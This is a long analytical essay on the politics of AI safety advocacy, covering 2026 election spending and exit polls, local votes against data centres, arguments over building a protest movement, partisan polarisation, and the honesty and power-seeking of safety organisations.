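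Brown's later career weakens this reply a little. He beat Husted to return to the Senate in 2026, partly by campaigning on unease about data centres, in a year when Fairshake spent $166 million and did badly. An industry's reputation for ending political careers can therefore fade even if no rival super PAC opposes it. But this took two years, which may be too long for people who expect transformative AI soon.

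Leicht himself does not recommend that safety donors stay out of politics. He expects large sums to flow into AI politics even if they all do, and wants the money to go through many organisations with different messages, some acceptable to Republicans and some to the left. Anthropic's flotation in November has since made many of its employees rich, so this advice will matter more in 2028. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million unspent and says it will return.

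### What voters said

Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending. Two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI will harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit's paraphrase. Gage reports that 56% in the same poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

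The second result combines AI with data centres, so the 56% would include both voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about human extinction. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports a separate exit poll in which data centres alone were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Data centres could therefore account for most of NBC's 56%.

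Most Republicans in the CBS poll also opposed a new data centre in their area, and they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. A politician could reasonably conclude from these polls that voters want protection from AI, but could not tell from them whether anyone would change their vote over a law on frontier models.

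## Popular movements and partisan division

Some campaigners want to remove that doubt by organising worried voters into a movement that politicians cannot overlook. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, advised safety groups and their funders against this in September 2025. His argument has five main premises:

1. Useful policy requests change as the technology changes, while a movement needs a fixed demand.
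2. Nobody can see the risk of extinction falling, so members cannot tell whether they are winning.
3. To draw a crowd, organisers must appeal to worries about jobs, the environment or big companies, and those causes will take the movement over.
4. Support that funders have organised looks manufactured, and opponents will use this to dismiss genuine support as well.
5. The public and politicians will judge the experts by the movement's most extreme members.

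If just the first two were true, a movement would mostly waste effort, but the other three imply that it would leave the cause worse off.

John Sherman, who makes videos about AI risk for a general audience, objected in a comment that no small group in San Francisco should decide who gets to talk about the danger. Leicht replied that he opposed only the strategic "building and incubating" of public involvement, and that a genuine movement would not need building. That last claim is doubtful, because the British campaign against the slave trade was begun by a small number of people, including former slaves, parliamentarians and lawyers, according to Transformer. They formed their committee in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. A campaign that took two decades would, however, be too slow for people who expect transformative AI soon.

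### Fixed demands and visible progress

Leicht argues that requests go out of date quickly. His examples are a pause at the level of GPT-4 and a limit on training runs of about 10^25 operations, and a movement built around either would now be asking for something unworkable. He contrasts such a movement with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one simple request.

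A reader drew the opposite lesson from Brexit, that a movement can survive a change in its demands. Less than a decade after the referendum, much of the same coalition had reassembled under the same leader, this time complaining that elites had thwarted Brexit. The reader admitted that this kind of survival seldom produces good policy.

Organisers can also choose a demand without technical details. According to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), the group Stop the AI Race demands only that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing if all the others credibly do the same. This demand contains no number that could become obsolete, and experts could work out the details later.

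However, such a movement gives its experts bargaining power only over a pause. Nobody could plausibly tell a senator that the marchers would reward a vote for better auditing standards. Leicht also worries that if the public instead has a vague wish for "AI regulation", politicians could satisfy it with rules that do little for safety.

Supporters of a broader movement reply that modest requests have failed too. They cite the veto of SB 1047 and conclude that campaigners should make a pause a respectable position before negotiating over anything smaller. But the weaker SB 53 passed, so modest requests have achieved something.

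The premise about invisible progress is harder to answer. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, and climate campaigners can measure temperatures. Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, told Transformer that the climate movement's many groups stay united because they all want to slow and reverse the heating. Campaigners against extinction risk have no comparable measure of progress. Demanding a pause partly solves this problem, because anyone can see whether a chief executive has promised one, though it is harder to see whether the promise is kept. Leicht notes that a company might stop releasing its best models but keep using them internally, which could look like a victory while making matters worse.

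### What draws a crowd

Protests against advanced AI grew in 2026 but stayed small. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that a PauseAI protest in London attracted a few dozen people in the summer of 2025. In February 2026, PauseAI marched with Pull the Plug, a new group whose founders include a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. In San Francisco, Michael Trazzi organised marches past the offices of the leading AI developers.

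Attendance estimates differ considerably. For the July march, Financial Express gives about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gives a lower count. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) covers the September march. For the November protest in London, ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) gives a higher figure than Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

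| March in 2026 | Estimates of attendance |
|---|---|
| London, February | 300 at its peak; 500 over the whole day, according to Pull the Plug |
| San Francisco, March | Nearly 200, according to Trazzi |
| San Francisco, 11 July | Over 200, or about 400 |
| San Francisco, 17 September | Dozens |
| London, 21 November | Hundreds, or roughly 1,000 |

For comparison, a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

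Message testing helps to explain the difference. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals concerned about AI safety, which favours campaigning on everyday harms.

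Social Change Lab got a similar result from a preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Each participant read about one kind of harm, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. The trial also measured action as well as stated intentions, and more than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

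Campaigners also cite a Seismic Foundation finding that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, who are also at the foundation, put concern at around 60% in various polls and described it as steady. The foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, so any claim about a trend has to compare that survey with an earlier poll, which may have asked a different question. The safer conclusion is that years of warnings have not made the public much more worried about extinction, rather than that they have halved its concern.

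Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* uses evidence of this kind to answer Leicht's fear of a takeover by other causes. Extinction already ranks last among the public's worries about AI, so people concerned about it may have to join a coalition to get it onto the agenda at all. Alex McCoy, who organises the left for the advocacy group Humans First, says the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these symptoms of one disease, which is that a few unaccountable investors and executives are gathering enormous power. He also expects Congress to act on AI whether or not safety groups take part, and thinks it will leave out their concerns if they stay away.

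Talking about extinction does not seem to harm the other causes. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. Leicht's concern is the reverse, that campaigning on the other causes could harm efforts to prevent extinction, and some of what he predicted has happened. When Pull the Plug marched through London again on 5 December 2026, it called for tighter regulation and a halt to new data centres. One marcher told ETV Bharat that AI was taking jobs, land and water while the wealth went to the top. A government could address most of these complaints without doing anything about superintelligence.

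### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives a slightly higher count of 44 restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) adds that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and that opponents of the industry put its spending advantage at about 100 to 1.

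The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where a large data centre was already going up. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, paid for some of the advertising himself. The mayor and the local chamber of commerce urged people to vote no, and a councillor warned that the developer might leave the town's jurisdiction and take the tax revenue with it. Thornton and Ford report in *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres* that about three quarters of the voters voted no.

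Some headlines wrongly described all these votes as bans. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) itself counts at least six outright bans on construction. Many of the other measures are temporary, some lasting only 180 days, or apply only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts.

A limit of 25 megawatts would barely hinder the training of a frontier model. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, the site could run

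25,000 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 17,900 chips.

At half speed, these would take about 130 days to finish a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53. A developer can also build in another county or abroad.

The effect on construction so far is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while developers expect to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. A much larger estimate, which covers all kinds of local opposition, is that $156 billion of construction stalled in 2025 alone. Opponents acted mainly because of electricity bills, water and noise, and most would presumably be content if the data centres were built elsewhere.

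These votes are still evidence that ordinary people can beat a rich industry. Voters won because the harm was nearby, they had a clear decision to make, and a few thousand votes were enough, but none of these conditions holds for frontier AI laws. A safety group that joins the campaign may gain members and local contacts, but it will have to persuade them separately to care about alignment.

### Paid messengers

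As Leicht predicted, critics now call the movement artificial. A conservative blog ran the headline *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), and David Sacks has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

Safety groups have given such critics some evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single video ControlAI paid another channel to make drew 1.6 million. The article also reports that the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit, planned to spend $100,000 a month on content about AI. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required the creators it supported to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

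Leicht's more serious prediction was that genuine opposition would also lose credibility. He credits the defeat of the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws to a populist-right revolt that was led by figures such as Steve Bannon and looked spontaneous, and he notes that PauseAI played only a small part in it. He thinks senators could have ignored the revolt if safety groups had visibly organised it.

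Accusations that AI protests were manufactured do not seem to have done the data centre campaigns much harm. Critics had been making them for months, yet the measures passed almost everywhere, and candidates who ran against data centres won. This may be because local residents had started many of the campaigns. Politicians might react differently to a large number of calls about a frontier AI bill, because they have fewer ways of checking who is behind them. Publishing who pays for what would reduce this risk, since funding does more damage when a journalist uncovers it than when it is disclosed from the start.

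### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. The authorities allege that the same man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas who had written about AI and "impending extinction". AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, and that his lawyer said he had been going through a mental health crisis. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

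The suspect in the attack on Sam Altman's home had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. In one, from December 2025, the suspect wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI said none of the messages contained an explicit call to violence. It condemned the attack in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), and the Future of Life Institute did the same within hours in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

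Some Silicon Valley figures still accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), and OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was flying to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. She told Fortune (2026) that she faced questions about the attack when she landed.

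So the movement lost time and some goodwill because of the attack, as Leicht's last premise implies. Lasting damage to the experts is harder to find. Three months later, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act with its emergency power to suspend dangerous models. Congress might have gone further without the attack, but the bill's history contains no evidence of that.

Transformer's essay on "normies" argues that a broader movement would make violence less likely by giving angry people something lawful to do. It notes that decades of climate activism, much of it framed in existential terms, have led to few attacks on oil executives. But the suspect in this case had access to a lawful movement for two years, so an outlet does not work for everyone. The essay also reports that many social media users outside the AI world cheered the attack, which suggests that some of the anger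 did not come from safety groups.

Safety organisations have tried to distance themselves from violent language. CAIS parted ways with Sherman just over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the wording. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its offices over an alleged threat from a senior member of Stop AI.

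### Research on protest and radical flanks

Leicht accepts that a radical wing can help moderates, provided the public sees the two as clearly separate. He doubts that safety groups could manage this, because they share donors and few outsiders can tell them apart.

The experiments mostly support his condition. For *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online studies with 2,772 people in total, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, whose radicalism the researchers varied. People supported the moderate group more when the second group used tactics such as destroying property. The moderate group looked less extreme by comparison, although its description had not changed.

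Radical tactics produced the effect, but radical aims did not. This is a problem for campaigners who hope that demanding a pause will make audits and reporting rules look moderate. PauseAI combines a radical aim with strictly lawful tactics, and that combination did not produce the effect. The participants also read about two clearly labelled groups, whereas the Altman attack showed how easily critics can conflate a lone suspect, a protest group and a research institute.

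A study of real protests found a smaller effect in the same direction. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have warmed to the charity. The study had no comparison group that was not exposed to the protests, so other news that week might explain part of the change.

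Both studies measured support for a moderate group rather than for the cause. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found in *The Activist's Dilemma* that extreme protests such as blocking roads reduced support for the movement carrying them out. Rogers sees both effects in Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular but made home insulation a much more prominent issue. The group said its own action had failed, while more moderate organisations gained ground and policy changed.

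Peaceful protest has better evidence behind it. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) compared places where it rained that day with places where it stayed dry, allowing for how likely rain was in each. Dry places had bigger rallies, and since the weather has nothing to do with local opinion, any later difference probably came from the size of the rallies. In the 2010 elections each additional protester brought the Republicans roughly 7 to 14 more votes, and members of Congress from dry places also voted more conservatively.

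At the same rate, the 400 people who marched in San Francisco in July would have moved between 2,800 and 5,600 votes. That is probably too optimistic, because the Tea Party drew hundreds of thousands of people to hundreds of towns, many of them in competitive districts, and one of the two main parties already agreed with most of what it wanted. It succeeded by pulling that party further in its own direction, and a movement that needs votes from both parties should be wary of copying this approach.

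### How climate change became a party issue

Climate change is the example of partisan division that AI campaigners fear most. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In the late 1990s, Gallup found that just under half of both Republicans and Democrats thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two fifths of Republicans did.

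Politicians also divided along party lines. In 2009 the House passed an emissions cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212, with the support of eight Republicans, but the Senate never passed it. The following year Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by a wide margin. Other Republicans could see that they might lose their own primaries if they took the same position.

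*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives three reasons for the partisan split over climate change. Fossil fuel companies spent decades and a great deal of money portraying climate change as a left-wing concern. The proposed remedies, such as regulation and international treaties, resembled policies the left already wanted. Activists then took up many other causes, so sceptical Republicans could conclude that climate policy was part of a package they disliked.

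Political scientists put more weight on party leaders than on activists when explaining the partisan divide over climate change. Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, studied decades of American news coverage and found that Republican voters grew more sceptical in response to what Democratic politicians said about the climate. If that is right, better discipline among activists would not have been enough to prevent the divide, because Republican voters were reacting to Al Gore and other leading Democrats.

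Several parts of this history apply to AI. A wealthy industry has much to lose from regulation, and its allies already use "doomer" as a label for a disliked group. The remedies again involve regulators and treaties. Party leaders have also started to take sides. Trump has said that communities that reject data centres will become "backwards and poor", while Democrats campaigned against the technology industry in November and won.

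Other parts of the comparison with climate politics do not fit. The fossil fuel companies were fairly united, but Anthropic pays for campaigns in favour of binding rules. Coal and oil employed many people in Republican states, whereas the leading AI companies are mostly in Democratic California. Republicans also have reasons to distrust AI, including children's safety, the power of technology companies and states' right to make their own laws. Doug Fiefia won his Utah primary after the White House had helped to kill his AI bill, unlike Inglis, who lost his primary.

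A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggested that AI might divide people differently, between nationalists and internationalists. One sign of this is that restricting China's access to chips appeals to people who would never accept a treaty with China. Both they and supporters of a treaty can say they are acting for safety.

### Opinion and votes by party

So far the public has not divided by party over whether AI is worrying. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In 2021 the figures were 45% and 31%, so the parties drew level mainly because Democrats became more worried. If Democrats' concern continues to rise faster, they will become clearly more worried than Republicans.

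Pew found that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. The gap probably reflects who was president as much as views about AI.

Opposition to data centres also crosses party lines, as the CBS exit poll showed. In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 72% of voters said they would oppose one in their community, and a Heatmap survey in August found 75%. In Ohio, researchers found little difference in opposition between cities, suburbs and farming areas.

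Votes in Congress are harder to read, because members have rarely voted on AI alone:

- In May 2025 nearly every House Republican voted for the budget bill that contained the moratorium on state AI laws, and every Democrat who voted opposed it. But the bill was mainly about taxes and spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against it.
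- When the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, the one dissenter was a Republican, Thom Tillis of North Carolina.
- The Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, passed the House in April 2025 by 409 votes to 2.

These votes suggest that the parties can agree on specific harms and on protecting the states. They give little evidence of whether the parties can agree on catastrophic risk, since the FRONTIER Act has not reached the floor of either house.

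### Staying between the parties

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that AI safety organisations should take no position on other subjects, that their best-known staff should keep their other opinions private, and that the organisations should look for champions in both parties. It gives the example of an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth but keeps posting about zoning reform, and argues that the posts would make people doubt the asteroid warning. The paper does not recommend avoiding politics altogether, because asking governments to regulate computing power is already political.

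Commenters objected that the left is the natural ally. One argued that the right wants only industrial growth and military power, and that safety-minded people who avoided the left had ended up working for the AI companies. The commenter thought that with more left-wing instincts, they might have distrusted the profit motive and opposed AI from outside. The author answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that does not work, which makes it an odd partner for people who fear that AI will become too capable. He also named Republicans who are worried about AI, including Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis.

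The November elections strengthened both arguments. Safety groups now need Democratic support to get anything through Congress, and they still need either President Trump's support or enough Republican votes to override his veto. An alliance with only the left could win hearings and amendments before 2029, but probably not a strong federal law.

Staying silent on other causes has few downsides, and it removes an easy excuse for dismissing the experts. However, it does not control what politicians say, which matters more on Merkley and Stecula's evidence. It also conflicts with the plan for a broad coalition, because a group that marches against job losses and data centres has taken on other causes. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, a new alliance, includes two unions and a student Democratic club, which helps it locally but would leave it poorly placed to persuade a Republican senator.

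One way to avoid this is to use separate messengers for each camp. Sherman wants "an army of surrogates", ordinary people who talk about AI in their own communities. Leicht prefers narrow organisations that each speak for a particular group. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated child abuse material. A parents' group or an artists' union can campaign on its own concern without committing other groups to it, and any damage from its mistakes is limited to that group.

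The climate research supports this approach, since people resist messages from the other party's leaders and may listen to their own. It has been tried on a small scale, with Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders all endorsing a declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI. The messengers could make incompatible promises, or turn out to share the same few donors, which would make the charge of manufactured support fair. Messengers who believe what they say and raise some of their own money are safer.

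Robin Hanson advises avoiding the contest between the parties. In *Policy Tug-O-War* (2007), he compared politics to a few ropes with a crowd pulling at each end. One more person at either end makes almost no difference, and has little reason to be confident about which end is right. He argued that somebody who wants to improve policy should pull the rope sideways, towards changes that neither side has thought about. Few people will resist, and a change that nobody has examined is more likely to be a real improvement.

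Several AI policies are still outside the main political disputes, including funding for the federal office that tests models, protection for whistleblowers, and standard forms for reporting incidents. Preemption of state AI laws was fairly obscure in early 2025, but opposing political sides now disagree over it, as they do over data centres.

Hanson's advice to pursue policies that don't divide the parties has two limits for safety groups. First, such policies can still face opposition from the industry. California's SB 1047 was vetoed even though Democrats held the governorship and both houses, so partisan division cannot explain its failure. Second, the method works because few people are paying attention, so it is a poor fit for a mass movement, which tries to attract attention. A small research group can use it to win funding for tests, but it is much less useful to anyone who wants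 to halt AI development, because the companies would resist a halt even if few voters had heard of it.

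## What political work does to honesty, judgement and legitimacy

People who work on obscure policies can also stay out of most partisan fights. Critics of political action fear that partisan fights make people reason badly, that pursuing power makes organisations dishonest, and that it lets a few experts and donors steer public policy without any right to. People often treat these objections as one, but they need different evidence. For example, a group could reason well and tell the truth and still have no right to make decisions for everyone else.

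### Politics and judgement

People who worry that politics makes thinking worse usually sum up the worry with the title of Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, *Politics is the Mind-Killer*. He argued that humans evolved in conditions where being on the wrong side of a political argument could get them killed, so they treat arguments as soldiers. Once they have chosen a side, they support every argument for it and attack every argument against it, because conceding a point feels like betraying an ally.

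Yudkowsky's advice was narrower than the title suggests. He told people making a point about science or rationality to avoid examples from current politics where possible. He criticised a standard puzzle in AI research: if Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, was Nixon a pacifist? Yudkowsky thought this example distracted readers and might make Republicans feel unwelcome in the field. But he said he was not telling anyone to be apolitical, and he called politics an important domain for individuals to apply their rationality to. Someone who follows his advice will leave jibes at either party out of a paper on alignment, but can still brief a senator.

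A well-known experiment seemed to support a more alarming claim, that people who are good at reasoning are the most biased. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues showed about 1,100 people a table of results that takes some arithmetic to read. For some of them the table was about a skin cream, and for others it was about gun control. Yu and Opfer give a similar problem in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* (2024). Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Many people compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. They should compare the proportions:

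223 ÷ (223 + 75) ≈ 75%, against 107 ÷ (107 + 21) ≈ 84%.

Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control, so the figures favour it.

In Kahan's experiment, people who were good with numbers did much better than others at interpreting data about a skin cream. When the data were about gun control, their skill helped only when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most divided. This would be bad news for safety organisations, which recruit people for this kind of ability.

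Several teams have failed to replicate the finding, although Kahan objected, in emails published as *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), that one of these studies differed too much from his in design and sample. To address such objections, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, twice the size of the original, and checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They tested gun control and four other divisive subjects.

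People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer favoured their side. But numerate people were more accurate whichever side the answer favoured, and they were no more biased than anyone else. On gun control, the bias was 19 points in the less numerate half of the sample and 2 points in the more numerate half, although chance could explain that difference.

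Partisan bias is real, but it varies a lot with the subject and the task. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) found no sign of it when 1,114 people read figures about the pandemic. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) found it when people read a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it a lot, so people may fall back on their politics partly because the arithmetic is tedious.

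These studies tested people who held political opinions, but advocates also have to argue for theirs regularly. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) examined the effect of arguing by surveying 473 people at international debating competitions, which assign sides at random. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters were already more likely to believe factual claims that helped their side, and more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win.

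The effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation on both measures, which is much smaller than in most laboratory studies. Raising the reward for accurate answers from 5 euros to 50 made no clear difference, and neither did an hour of listening to the other side. More experienced debaters were less biased about the facts but just as overconfident.

Lobbyists defend a position for years, and nobody knows whether the resulting bias grows over that time. But it should affect anyone whose job is to defend something, including an employee who defends a company's release schedule or a researcher who justifies a research programme to funders. Abstaining from politics would therefore remove only one source of the bias. A more useful precaution is to have people who are not campaigning for a bill also judge whether it is any good.

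### Vouching, secrecy and grift

Raemon, who works on the forum LessWrong, proposed a similar division of labour in December 2025. In *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?*, he wrote that he wanted a powerful political bloc to help stop dangerous AI, but feared that the obvious ways of building one would destroy the intellectual honesty of the community behind it.

He argued that much of the world runs on "mutual reputation alliances", in which people recommend each other and keep quiet about each other's faults. A donor who wants to know whether a candidate keeps promises has to ask people who have worked with that candidate, and they often belong to the same alliance. Others stay silent because powerful people can retaliate, such as by suing for libel. Money also attracts people who have learned what to say. Raemon recalls hearing, when FTX money was plentiful, that anyone could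 get funding by claiming to care about the right causes. Since campaigners and researchers are often friends or the same people, he expects the pressure not to ask questions to spread from one group to the other.

His main remedy is independent watchdogs who would investigate candidates privately while a campaign was still raising money quietly, and publish their findings afterwards. He does not want them to form an organisation, because colleagues would hesitate to risk each other's reputations. He would also keep them separate from the people who rally donors. He wants candidates to make public commitments that would be damaging to break, and he wants prediction markets where people bet on whether a politician will keep a promise. A watchdog with a good betting record could then ask donors to trust a judgement based on private information.

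Difficult commitments are better evidence of a candidate's sincerity than statements are. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of candidates sincerely care about AI safety, and that all of them say they care, as do 80% of the rest. A candidate who says so then has a 24% chance of being sincere (0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.64)), so a donor learns almost nothing from the statement. Now suppose that 30% of the sincere candidates have fought for a difficult AI bill, but only 2% of the others have. A candidate who has done so has a 79% chance of being sincere (0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.016)).

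Raemon's own $7,000 donation to Alex Bores is a good test of the remedies. He had also given to Carrick Flynn in 2022, but felt uneasy because the main argument he had heard for Flynn was that he was an effective altruist. Raemon did not trust Bores's supporters to have noticed any serious character flaws either, but he donated because Bores had got the RAISE Act through the legislature.

A watchdog would have distinguished well between these two candidates. Flynn had no legislative record, and a few calls to Oregon would have revealed his weak local ties. Bores also does better on the test of whether a candidate has given something up for his commitments, although someone would have had to decide whether he betrayed his bill or made a sensible bargain when it lost its ban on unsafe releases. A prediction market would have helped less. A bet on whether Bores would introduce a safety bill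 in Congress can be settled only if he wins, so his defeat would have cancelled it, and nobody would have learned who had judged him correctly.

All three remedies test a candidate's honesty, but the value of the donation also depended on Bores's opponent, who wanted to regulate AI too. At the rate Stein-Perlman guessed for Flynn's race, $7,000 had about a 1 in 71,000 chance of changing the result.

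One commenter asked who would oversee the watchdogs. Raemon answered that readers could check the published reports, and that the system only had to be good enough to justify many more donations. This works for votes and public statements, but less well for private testimony about someone's character, because readers cannot check a source who has to stay anonymous. Raemon thinks such testimony is the evidence donors lack most.

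### Softened beliefs

Organisations that keep out of open campaigning to protect their reputations can be dishonest in a different way. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe describe reasoning they heard from many people in AI safety, business and politics. These people would like progress towards advanced AI to stop, but think this is infeasible, so they argue for something milder. They keep quiet about their extreme belief because it might damage their credibility, while taking care not to tell an outright lie. Leahy and Gabe consider this lying anyway, because it predictably misleads the audience.

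Nate Soares made a related complaint in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks many safety advocates are far too cowardly, especially in policy work. His example was friends who had helped to draft California's SB 1047, whom he had advised to be much more explicit that AI could cause human extinction. He described the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, which is unfair because the bill would have prohibited some releases. Blunter language probably would not have prevented the veto either, since Newsom objected to the bill's scope.

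Alfour (2026), who designed ControlAI's plan for approaching legislators, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most policy groups worry about seeming respectable because they mistakenly think their problem is persuasion. He says most politicians have never heard of the danger. The signatures ControlAI collected from politicians in Britain give his argument some support, though signing required little of them.

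Others think these critics go too far. One commenter found Leahy and Gabe's essay, *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*, "quite misleading and unnecessarily adversarial", while disclosing friendships with many of the groups it criticised. The critics sometimes assume that everyone who is afraid secretly wants a halt. A person can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still honestly doubt that a halt is the best policy, since it would have serious drawbacks and might fail. In the dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a former Conjecture employee agreed that people who hide their full beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest. But after moving to Washington, the same person had become more sympathetic to those who work with government, and thought that "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words.

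A reasonable test is whether the listener would feel deceived on learning what the speaker really thinks. By this test, a lobbyist can spend a whole meeting on incident reports without mentioning extinction. But if a senator asks whether the reports would make AI safe, and the lobbyist believes that only a halt would, it would be misleading to answer that they are "a good first step". Likewise, a safety group can campaign about jobs if it cares about them and would welcome a law that protected them. But if it would drop the subject once it got its rules on frontier models, its allies have a right to know that.

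### Bids for power

Even if AI safety organisations are candid, a few hundred experts and their donors may have more influence than they should. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking". He meant that it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, tries to shape the values of AI systems, recruits students and prefers to hire people who share its concerns. He thought it was more power-seeking than most advocacy groups because its members focus on results, feel that time is short and mostly approach elites.

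Outsiders cannot see a group's motives, and a selfish group would do many of the same things as a well-meaning one. People therefore resist bids for power without paying much attention to the reasons given for them. Ngo's examples of this backlash include criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial press coverage and the rise of a movement for faster, open-source AI. He expected the struggle for control of AI to get harder as more people realised how valuable that control would be, because people who are extremely good at winning power would join in.

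He recommended work that informs the public or prevents power from becoming concentrated, and wanted safety groups to care more about whether officials are competent than whether they already agree with them. He also warned against believing that it is one's job to make sure things go well. Anyone who has to guarantee the outcome will be tempted to control everybody who might spoil it, and to seek still more control when they resist.

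Ngo said little about AI companies, on the grounds that people already expect them to seek power. But the comparison with them matters, because asking Congress for audits is a much smaller bid for power than building a superintelligence, and Congress can refuse. MIRI once planned to build the first superintelligence itself or help a like-minded project do it. That plan would have avoided politics almost entirely, but it was the biggest bid for power any safety organisation has made. Ngo's argument therefore counts more heavily against avoiding politics in that way than against lobbying openly.

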